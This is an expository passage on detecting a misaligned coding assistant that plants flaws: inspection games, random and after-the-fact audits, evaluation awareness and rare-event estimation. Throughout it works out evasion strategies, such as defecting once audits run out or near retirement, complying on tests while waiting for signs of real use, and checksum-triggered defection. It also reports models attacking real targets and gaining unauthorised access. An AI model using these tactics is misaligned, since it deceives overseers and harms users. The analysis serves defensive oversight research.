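Over the whole game, the inspector chooses the first period with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2. The last period gets extra weight because of the penalty. If a catch ended the game but carried no further penalty, the inspector would choose each period with probability 1/3.

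Suppose instead that the violator intends two violations, each with a reward of 1. The inspector now expects to lose 3/4 instead of 1/2, but it should still inspect first with probability 1/4. Von Stengel's main result is that the best inspection schedule always depends only on the number of periods left, the number of inspections left and the penalty factor, not on how many violations the violator intends or what each is worth.

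This is useful because an auditor does not know how many defections have already gone undetected. Under von Stengel's conditions, the best schedule does not depend on that number, so the auditor does not have to guess it.

The proof holds only if the other party can violate at most once per period, an inspection always exposes a violation in the same period, and the first catch ends the game. A caught violator keeps its earlier gains, and its payoff depends only on how many violations succeed and whether it is ever caught. The penalty must also be proportional to the reward of the violation caught. Von Stengel proves that this last condition is necessary, so a flat fine for violations of different value would make the best schedule depend on the violator's plans. The proof does not cover inspections that miss violations or raise false alarms.

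Commitment helps the inspector in this game too, but only while it has inspections left. If the inspector commits to the same schedule, the violator complies until it sees the last inspection and then violates in every remaining period, up to its intended number of violations. In the three-period game with one intended violation, the inspection happens before the last period half the time, and the violation that follows accounts for the inspector's whole expected loss of 1/2.

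How much commitment helps the inspector depends on how much it loses when it catches a violation. Even a caught violation is usually a loss, since it shows that deterrence failed. If that loss is half the loss from a successful violation, the inspector's expected loss is 0.8 without commitment and 0.5 with it.

The risk-free violations at the end are possible because the assistant can see when the audit budget runs out. If a company buys 200 reviews a year and uses the last in October, an assistant that tracks them can violate in November without being audited. Auditing each action independently with a fixed probability avoids this, because no audit makes the next one less likely. Hiding past audits from the assistant also helps, and a model with no memory between tasks cannot count them.

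### Announcing the odds and hiding the draw

An auditor can announce the probability of an audit without revealing which actions it will audit. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates what happens when the auditor reveals both. The setting is based on European rules that require online platforms and AI providers to report repeatedly on their own conduct. A simulated firm reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks some of the rounds. The benchmark tests five reporting tactics against five audit policies. It assigns no payoffs and does not solve for an equilibrium, so it shows how the tactics fare against the policies but not which tactics a firm would choose.

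The auditor picks four rounds at random to check. A firm that knows which four can report honestly in those rounds and overstate the figure by five percentage points in all the others without ever being caught. A policy that steps up auditing after a suspicious report does no better when the firm knows its basic schedule, because the auditor never sees a suspicious report.

When Burnat and Davidson kept the random draw private, the result reversed. They tested one firm that overstated its figure in every round and another that guessed the audit schedule and was honest only in the rounds it guessed. The auditor caught both in all 30 simulations, after an average of 1.3 rounds for the first firm and 2.1 for the second. A firm that guesses four of the 12 rounds has a 1 in 495 chance of covering all four audits.

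Secrecy does not help against every tactic. In the benchmark, the auditor accepts any report that sampling error could explain. A firm that bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 widens that margin from about 3 percentage points to about 10. It can then overstate its figure by five points and pass every ordinary audit, even when the auditor examines the false report. A rule that rejects reports based on fewer than 500 cases catches the firm at the first check, but it would also penalise an honest firm that had only a few cases. For a coding assistant, the corresponding rule would require enough documentation for a reviewer to judge each change, because auditing work that nobody can assess deters very little.

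### When the only penalty is withdrawal

Fines and treaties work on parties with something to lose. An AI company that catches its assistant planting a flaw can withdraw it from use, but the assistant may lose nothing except its future opportunities. This corresponds to a penalty factor of zero in von Stengel's game. The proportionality condition then holds automatically, and the best schedule is a simple random sample in which every set of periods is equally likely.

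A violator that violates as often as possible, with every violation worth the same, can then expect

(n − m)/(m + 1)

successes over n periods with m inspections. For 10,000 tasks and 200 audits this is 48.8, almost the same as the 49 escapes that a fixed audit share of 2% allows. Random sampling is therefore the best that the auditor can do in this game, but it limits the harm without deterring anything.

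Whether withdrawal can deter the assistant depends on what it expects from staying in use. Let V be the value of its remaining service, measured in planted flaws. A defection now gives it 1 + V if it escapes and nothing if the auditor catches it. If honest work on the present task is worth very little, the assistant complies only when

V > (1 − a)/a

With a 2% audit share, the threat of withdrawal deters an assistant only if its future is worth more to it than planting 49 flaws. An assistant that values only planting flaws can expect to plant at most 49, so its future is never worth enough. Withdrawal does not deter such an assistant at any audit share below 100%.

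An assistant that also values honest work has more to lose. Suppose it values each properly completed task a hundredth as much as a flaw, audits happen at once, and it knows when its service will end. It complies while thousands of tasks lie ahead, but near the end it has too little left to protect. Backward calculation, as in the three-period game, shows that it defects on each of its last 227 tasks and gets away with about 48.5 flaws on average. The auditor could not foresee this from its long honest record, and the total harm is almost as great as from an assistant that never valued honest work.

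The company can prevent this by keeping the end date unpredictable. If the assistant can always expect at least 4,850 more tasks on average, it never does better by defecting. Announcing a retirement date, or letting the assistant learn that a successor is ready, removes this protection. A company that does either should raise the audit share for the remaining period or take the assistant off sensitive work.

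These calculations assume that the company knows the assistant's values, but it doesn't. If the company chooses a low audit share because it wrongly believes that the assistant fears a heavy penalty, it may not deter defections and will also catch fewer of them. On average, 99 defections escape before the first catch at an audit share of 1%, compared with 9 at 10%.

In the foreword to the monograph by Avenhaus and Krieger, Okada notes that inspectors who want to deter a violation have to estimate what the other party wants. If they instead assume that it will violate and try to catch it as early as possible, their best strategy depends only on technical quantities such as the probability of detection. This suggests a safer approach for an AI company, which can measure those quantities at least roughly. The company can set the audit share by the number of undetected defections it could tolerate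 from an assistant that no penalty deters, and then announce that share in case a penalty would deter the assistant.

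## Models that can tell a test from real use

Everything the company infers from its 1,000 tests depends on the *equal-rates premise*, that the assistant defects at the same rate in tests as in customer use. The confidence bounds and the best rate for a defector are both calculated from the chance of passing the tests, so they apply to real use only if this premise holds. The premise is safe for a soldering machine, but *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) points out that testing AI agents in simulated environments depends on the agents being unable to tell those environments from the real world.

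### When the premise fails completely

If the assistant always knows whether a task is a test, it can defect at one rate on tests and another in real use. As Kovařík and colleagues describe, a misaligned assistant that cares only about real use will then comply on every test and defect on every real task, so it is certain to pass and plants 10,000 flaws. A harmless assistant would also pass every test, so the company should still put the probability of misalignment at 50%, and a million more tests would not change that.

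The tests still have one use, which is to show what a model can do. An assistant that writes secure code 1,000 times is evidently able to write it, so the company can worry less about flaws that come from lack of skill. Poor results are harder to interpret because a model may fail on purpose to hide an ability.

A system can behave differently in tests than in real use without reasoning about tests. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch temporarily to a cleaner mode. Kovařík and colleagues also cite an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers wanted to keep replication rates low but checked them only during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the other episodes.

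### Waiting for a sure sign of real use

Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can only sometimes tell whether it is being tested. On each task it sees either nothing informative or a sure sign, which is something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. It keeps no memory between tasks. It does best to comply when it sees a sure sign of a test, because a flaw there gains it nothing, and to defect when it sees a sure sign of real use, because defecting there cannot affect a test result.

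The assistant's best choice on a task with no sign depends on the number of tests, its preferences and how common the signs are. It may do best to always comply, always defect or randomise. Kovařík and colleagues explain that if real tasks usually carry a sure sign, a task without one is probably a test, so the assistant complies and waits for what they call a green flag.

In the coding example, the signs can be surprisingly rare. Let Q be the share of real tasks with a sure sign of real use, and suppose that tests carry no signs. If the assistant defects on unmarked tasks with probability p, the number of flaws it can expect to plant is

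(1 − p)ⁿ × [Q + (1 − Q)p] × M

Differentiating shows that the best p is above zero only if Q is below 1/(n + 1). If the assistant starts to defect on unmarked tasks at some tiny rate ε, it adds about εM flaws but has about an nε chance of failing the tests and losing the QM flaws it could have planted safely. The expected loss is about nεQM, which exceeds the gain once nQ exceeds 1. Against 1,000 tests, an assistant that gets a sure sign on more than one real task in 1,001 does best to behave perfectly on all the others.

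The next table compares an assistant that never sees a sign with one that gets a sure sign on one real task in 10,000. The averages are for 10,000 real tasks and count the times the assistant fails the tests.

| Tests | Average flaws, no signs | Average flaws, with signs | Chance of passing, with signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 37 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 1 | 100% |
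| 100,000 | 0.037 | 1 | 100% |

The first few thousand tests reduce the harm almost as much as they would if there were no signs. By 10,000 tests, the assistant has stopped defecting on unmarked tasks. Further tests leave the average at one flaw, because the assistant plants that flaw in the one task where it knows nobody is testing it. A clean result is also no longer evidence about whether the assistant is misaligned.

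An ordinary flaw that appears in one of every 10,000 tasks may be tolerable. But if one success is enough, a model can comply on every task that lacks a sure sign of real use and defect when one appears. If one in 10,000 real tasks has such a sign, the model has a 63% chance of encountering at least one in 10,000 real tasks, and is practically certain to encounter one in ten million.

### When extra tests still help

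If the sure signs instead appear only in tests, an unmarked task is more likely to be real and is the assistant's best opportunity to defect. Kovařík and colleagues call holding out for such a task waiting for a yellow flag. The assistant can still end up defecting in a test, because some tests are unmarked too.

If 90% of the 1,000 tests carry a sign that they are tests, the company has in effect run only 100, and worst-case undetected harm rises from 3.7 flaws to 37. If only one test in 2,000 is unmarked, the assistant's best strategy is to defect on every unmarked task. It then passes all 1,000 tests 61% of the time and, when it passes, plants a flaw in each of the 10,000 real tasks. With 10,000 tests, its best defection rate on unmarked tasks falls to one in five, and its chance of passing falls to 37%. This cuts the average number of flaws from about 6,100 to about 740. The extra tests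 are well worth running, but the company would gain far more by removing the signs.

Real hints are seldom certain, but the model extends easily to uncertain ones. Suppose that some feature appears k times as often in real tasks as in tests, and the assistant defects only when it sees that feature. For the same risk in the tests, it now plants k times as many flaws in real use. As long as the feature turns up at least about once in the test suite, worst-case undetected harm becomes

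0.37 × kM/n

An uncertain hint that the model is in real use does limited damage, because more tests still reduce the harm in proportion. If a feature of real use never appears in tests, more testing can't reduce the harm below a certain level. The company can make that feature an uncertain hint by including it in its tests. Kovařík and colleagues expect more capable AI to help developers write realistic tests but also to be better at telling them from reality, and they leave open which ability will improve faster.

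### Imperfect recall

An agent has *imperfect recall* if it can forget information it once had. Developers sometimes want this for reasons unrelated to testing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it has learned about everyone else.

Chen and colleagues use imperfect recall to hide from a possibly misaligned AI whether a task is real. In their setup, the developer can only simulate the task as often as it likes and keep the AI from remembering earlier rounds. The developer can't restrict what the AI does or punish it. Kovařík and colleagues note that a developer can get the same effect by testing one copy and releasing another, if the released copy can't tell that the testing is over.

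Testing then has two effects. It screens out misaligned systems, because one that defects some of the time will probably do so in a test and never reach users. It also disciplines the AI, because a system that avoids defecting to pass the tests must behave equally well in real use. As the earlier results showed, the system's preferences determine which effect dominates, and the developer can strengthen either as much as it likes by adding tests. *Friend or Foe* (2025) calls this reaching the "first best", the economists' term for the outcome the developer could secure if it knew the AI's aims.

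These results assume that the developer commits to its testing plan. Chen and colleagues find that without this commitment, screening still works if the AI has imperfect recall but doesn't help at all if it has a full memory. Intuitively, a developer that has not bound itself will release the system once further testing no longer seems worthwhile. A system that remembers its tests can work out when that will be and behave until then, but one without memory can't, because it doesn't know how many tests it has passed.

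Chen and colleagues also find that screening still works when the AI gets some information about where it is. Testing reveals nothing in the green-flag case, and the difference lies in what the AI loses by complying. Take a system that gains 9 by defecting on a real task, loses 1 by complying on it and gets 0 if the developer never releases it. If it sees a sure sign of real use only 5% of the time and complies otherwise, its average payoff from release is 9 × 0.05 − 0.95, or −0.5, so it would do better to stay unreleased. To gain from release, it must also defect on at least 5.3% of unmarked tasks, and then its chance of passing 100 unmarked tests is below 0.5%. Once the signs appear on more than 10% of real tasks, the system gains from release even if it defects only when it sees one, and the tests stop working. A system that loses nothing by complying, like the coding assistant in the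 table, can wait for much rarer signs and still gain from release.

Imperfect recall also can't stop a model from recognising a test by its content. Current models often start a conversation with no memory of previous ones, so what they infer from the current task is the more pressing concern.

### How often models suspect a test

By late 2026, the strongest models routinely considered whether they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*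 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report accompanying AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it counts only transcripts in which readings of the model's internal states connected its treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice it made. An investigator with tools for taking those readings reviewed transcripts of automated behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings made this connection. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models.

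### What suspicion shows about behaviour

A model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of tests might consider it just as often in real use, in which case its suspicion doesn't help it tell the two apart. Its ability to distinguish them depends on the difference between the two rates, and AISI's figure covers only tests.

Suppose a defecting assistant suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests and 90% of real tasks, and plants flaws only when it suspects nothing. It then suspects nothing in 10% of real tasks and 4% of tests, a ratio of 2.5. With 1,000 tests, the worst-case undetected harm across 10,000 real tasks rises to about 9 flaws, from 3.7 for an assistant that can't tell tests from real use. If the assistant suspected a test in only 6% of real tasks, the ratio would be 23.5 and the harm about 86 flaws, so the 96% figure alone doesn't determine the harm.

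A model can accurately recognise a test and still behave as it would in real use. cheema distinguishes evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving consistently whether or not the model believes it is being tested. A company can rely on its tests if the model is invariant, even if it is fully aware. cheema criticises Anthropic's published assessment for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

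To measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour, an experimenter has to change that belief and keep everything else the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Some runs included an added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

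This is fairly direct evidence that a belief about testing can change behaviour, though it comes from one task and a few days of work that peralice calls very tentative. A fivefold difference between real use and tests would raise the coding company's worst case from 3.7 flaws to about 18. But the experiment compared a labelled test with an unlabelled one, and Fable 5.2 may have suspected the unlabelled one too, so the gap between tests and real use could be larger than fivefold. It could also be smaller, since real tasks are seldom labelled.

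A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always behave better. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

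Good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because a model that was only trying to pass would behave well too. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind could not settle this, since clean results would fit both explanations.

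### Choosing what to audit after the act

The company can avoid this problem by auditing real work and waiting until the assistant has finished before choosing at random which logged actions to review. The assistant may know that a task is real, but it cannot tell whether the task will be reviewed, because nobody has chosen yet. The reviewed actions are a random sample of the work the company cares about, so the equal-rates premise holds whatever the assistant can recognise, and the defection rate in the sample equals the overall rate, apart from chance.

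An assistant that passes every test and then defects on every real task gets an average of 49 flaws past a 2% audit before it is caught, instead of 10,000. An assistant that defects only when it sees a sure sign of real use, which appears on one task in 10,000, faces the same 2% risk of being caught each time it defects.

This works only if the log is complete and the assistant can't alter it. If some tasks go unlogged, the assistant can again look for a difference, now between logged and unlogged tasks. Reviewers must also be able to judge an action from its record. 凤凰网 mentions that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If all work is open to audit, shorter reasoning would not make the sample unrepresentative, but it could give reviewers less to go on and so lower their sensitivity.

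The main drawback is that the harm may already be done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, because its first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it.

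Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. If it had read only a random 2% of them, and each incident had occupied a single transcript, it would have had about an 8% chance of finding at least one of the four incidents. It would have found all four by reading every transcript, but only after the models had entered the systems. To prevent a single catastrophic act, the company needs evidence before the act, which it can't get from a sample of finished work.

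## Estimating a low rate without waiting for the act

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. An auditor who can read those probabilities can see how close the model came to defecting, even in runs where it didn't. These near misses are much more common than defections, so the auditor may be able to estimate a low defection rate p with far fewer than the 1/p runs it takes, on average, to see one defection.

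### Probabilities of outputs that never appear

Suppose the coding assistant must choose a method for scrambling stored passwords, and could plant a flaw by choosing an obsolete one. In one run, it chooses a sound method but gives the obsolete one a probability of 1 in 10,000. The auditor can read that probability from the single run. An auditor who looked only at finished code would need 10,000 runs of the same task, on average, to see the flaw once.

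*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's token probabilities to measure very small probabilities precisely. One of the events it studies is a particular token appearing anywhere in a 50-token passage. Each run adds up the probabilities that the model gave to that token at each position, stopping once the token appears. On average, this sum equals the probability of the event. Every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears, and a single run provides estimates for every token in the vocabulary. For the rarest events reported with GPT-2, a small language model, the standard error is below 1% of the estimate.

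This works because the event depends on one token. But a security flaw can take many forms and extend over many lines, so the auditor would need to know, at each point in the code, the probability that a flaw eventually follows. Before the first token, that probability is the rate the auditor wants to estimate. Yang and colleagues point out that an exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, and GPT-2 can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token passages.

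Whether token probabilities can reveal a strategic defector before it acts depends on where it gets its randomness. Suppose the assistant defects on one task in 1,000 and leaves the choice to the random draw that selects each token. Every task then has some point at which the assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of defecting, and an auditor who knows where to look can find this on the first task. But the assistant could instead take its cue from the task, for example by planting a flaw whenever a checksum of the instructions ends in 000. Its defection rate is the same, but the probability of a flaw is now close to zero on 999 tasks and close to one on the other, so token probabilities on the 999 tasks reveal nothing. They also reveal nothing if the assistant waits for a sure sign of real use and the audit doesn't contain one.

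### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. They measure this for a small set of queries and use the highest values to forecast the highest values in a much larger set.

Suppose a company has 1,000 test queries and expects 100,000 in use. It measures the elicitation probability of each test query and ranks them. One query in 100 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁵. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here 5/6. The exponent should then go from −5 to about −4.17 for the worst query in 10,000, and to about −3.47 for the worst in 100,000. The company should therefore expect its riskiest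 query in use to have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or one in 3,000, although no test query came close to that.

Jones and colleagues plot −log(−log p) for each query, where p is its elicitation probability, against the logarithm of how rare such a query is, and fit a straight line to the ten highest values. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

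The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. In most of the tests, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, because the probability of a fixed sentence can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without repeated sampling. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any one query in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the behaviour.

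The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Forecasts from 1,000 queries of the chance that at least one reply would contain the sentence were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average. That chance could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

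Another test came closer to measuring defection. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. They forecast how often a system prompt would make the misaligned answer the more likely one, using only test sets in which no prompt did. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

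When the behaviour can take many forms, the company has to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling, which takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number with *importance sampling* in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They run an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For example, if half of the copy's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original, the estimated rate for the original is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They create the copy by adjusting the model's internal activations in a direction that separates unsafe replies from safe ones. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

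Yang and colleagues estimate much lower rates by training a copy of the model to produce the event. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, they needed about 1,100 samples from the copy to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time. Direct sampling would have taken about 92 million. Training each copy took another 38,400 samples. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in text from GPT-2, and the training process used that token's probability to measure progress.

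Importance sampling can badly underestimate a rate if the copy misbehaves differently from the original. If the company's altered copy writes obvious back doors but the assistant would plant subtle weaknesses, the subtle ones will rarely appear in the sample. Someone must also recognise the flaws that do appear. Angell and colleagues note that the AI judges they use are fallible and that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could do undetected harm.

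Extrapolation depends on a smooth tail, where the risk of the worst queries can be predicted from moderately risky ones. Ordinary failures seem to have a roughly smooth tail. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one question, rewording raised the estimated probability for the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. They could still use 30% of their queries to predict the worst risks among the other 70%.

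An assistant that defects on a checksum has no such tail. If it defects on one task in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the company's 1,000 test tasks triggers it, in which case ordinary testing would expose it without a forecast. If none do, the ten highest elicitation probabilities reflect only accidental flaws, and so does the forecast. Jones and colleagues also assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, which a model that recognises tests can exploit. They checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 tests to ten million uses is a ten-thousandfold increase.

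### Reaching a rare event in steps

*Subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001 to estimate small failure probabilities, reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. To use it, the auditor needs a measure of severity to tell which harmless outcomes were closest to being harmful.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model writes an extremely long reply. The auditor runs 1,000 random prompts and ranks the replies by length. The longest 100 set the first threshold, which a reply therefore has about a 0.1 chance of reaching. The auditor then makes small random changes to those 100 prompts, rejecting any change that takes the reply back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts in the new set. The changes must also preserve how common different prompts are in the original distribution. The longest 100 replies in the new set determine the second threshold,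 and so on. After four such steps, suppose 300 of the 1,000 replies reach the length the auditor cares about. The estimated probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.00003

or 3 in 100,000. Because 100 prompts carry over at each step, this takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 runs. Direct sampling would take about 33,000 runs, on average, to produce one such reply. It would take about 830,000 to produce 25, enough for a standard error of about 20%. Subset simulation has errors of its own, which build up from step to step.

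Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the method to 12 language models with a system called RareTrap. They measure two failures that waste computing power: replies of at least 20,000 tokens in most tests, and extreme repetition. RareTrap needs only a model's replies, not its internals, so it also works on commercial models. It starts with 200 prompts and stops there if at least 20 of them produce the failure. Otherwise it continues with sets of 1,000. The tests took between 200 and 3,700 runs each. With the same source of prompts, the estimated chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens varied widely:

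| Model | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.034% | 3,700 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and about a third of the final set reached 20,000. The study's lowest estimate was about 2 in 10,000, for replies of at least 6,000 tokens from the same model with less reasoning effort.

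Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases. In each, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about its accuracy at much lower probabilities. The estimates also don't predict what users will see, because the prompts are 40-token strings that RareTrap builds from random numbers and the vocabulary of a second, usually smaller model. Changing that second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

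A reply of 8,000 tokens is clearly partway to 20,000, but secure code usually isn't partway to a planted flaw. If an auditor scores code as 1 for a planted flaw and 0 otherwise, almost every task ties at 0 and the method has no intermediate scores to work through. The auditor could instead rank code by how suspicious it looks to a reviewer, but a defector that writes spotless code until it defects would look less suspicious than an honest but careless assistant. The successive steps would then lead the auditor towards careless code and away from the tasks that trigger a defection.

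The auditor might do better to measure severity by the assistant's own probability of writing a flaw. This could work if the probability rises gradually as tasks become more sensitive, from trivial scripts through payment pages to login systems. It would fail if a checksum triggers the defection, because a task whose checksum ends in 001 is no closer to triggering it than any other. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) measures progress from the model's internal representations and reports tests on an event with a probability of about 9 in 100,000. This measure might reveal progress that the text doesn't show, provided the defector's internal state also changes gradually.

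### Estimating from the model's internals

The methods described so far need examples of the behaviour, or of something close to it. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, have been looking for methods that don't. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers an AI engineering assistant that might cause a catastrophe on rare inputs. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for such inputs and train the model to behave well on them. This may fail if the model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well only while it believes it is in training. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

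*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) turns the problem into a benchmark. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a model output a particular token. The models always choose the most probable next token, so all the randomness is in the inputs, as it is for an assistant that defects based on a checksum of its input. The true probabilities lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured them with about 4.3 billion runs, but each estimation method is allowed only 65,536.

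One method uses activations, the numbers that a network calculates on the way to its output. It records the final activations from ordinary inputs and splits each set into two parts. It then pairs the first part from every input with the second part from every other, and calculates what share of these artificial combinations would produce the target token. Suppose the token appears only when both parts have unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the token appears once in 100 million inputs, so 65,536 runs will almost certainly not include it. But they will include about 6.5 unusual examples of each part, which make about 43 successful pairs among 4.3 billion combinations, matching the true rate of one in 100 million.

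The method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling over inputs. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. They describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a scrambled number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone who knows how hashes work can estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. Similarly, an auditor who discovered that the coding assistant was checking for 000 could estimate its defection rate at about one in 1,000 without finding a task that triggers it.

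*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark and applies a close relative of subset simulation to activations instead of prompts. It measures severity by how far the target token falls short of the model's first choice, so even an ordinary output shows how close the target was to being chosen. The method draws artificial activations from a distribution fitted to real ones, keeps those closest to the target, varies them and repeats.

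They also changed how the benchmark scores errors. Wu and Hilton used a penalty of

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where t is the true probability and e the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. But an estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton got round this by adjusting each method's estimates with the help of the true probabilities, which a company auditing a real model would not have. Parulekar and Liu's penalty stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

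That choice affects which method does best. With roughly equal penalties, the new method beat the others on two of the three models and tied with the older activation method on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method did best because it tends to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer it, although many false alarms would make its warnings easier to ignore.

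These models have one to four layers, and the events are single tokens. Parulekar and Liu warn that their estimates do not certify safety and that some of the artificial activations may not match any real text. For a coding assistant, the company would first need a precise definition of a flaw. Wu and Hilton suggest asking a second model whether the code contains a bug and treating its final "yes" as the event. To catch a deceptively aligned model, they suggest drawing inputs from a distribution broad enough to include anything the model might meet in use, and estimating whether the model would ever cause a catastrophe on those inputs. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that an honest model could not meet it by accident.

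Both activation methods extrapolate from ordinary activations, so they too assume a kind of smooth tail. If a defector has an internal switch that is off in all 65,536 runs, recombining those runs cannot turn it on, and a smooth curve fitted to them gives no reason to expect it. An estimate that accounted for the switch would have to come from the network's weights, as in the hash example. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reorganised its work around outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what networks output (Eric, *ARC progress update*). Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 result of this kind that can beat sampling even on some low-probability events, but it applies to untrained networks with random weights, which contain no learned defection to detect.

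### An experiment on trained defectors

None of these tests involved a model known to be hiding its failures. Researchers could fill this gap by training copies of a coding model to plant flaws at known rates, from one task in 1,000 to one in a million. Some copies would decide when to plant a flaw through the random draw of tokens, some would use a checksum, and some would wait for a sign of real use. The researchers would know the checksum and the sign, so they could calculate those copies' true rates without sampling. They would also include honest copies that make occasional mistakes.

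Auditors would then estimate each copy's defection rate from, say, 10,000 runs, without being told which copies were which. To pass, a method would have to come within a factor of ten of the true rate more often than direct sampling does with the same number of runs, without classifying honest copies as defectors. The researchers should then train the defectors to lower the auditors' estimates while keeping their true rates the same, and repeat the test. The repeat matters because Wu and Hilton propose training models to reduce the estimated probability of bad behaviour, which might hide the behaviour from the estimator instead of removing it.

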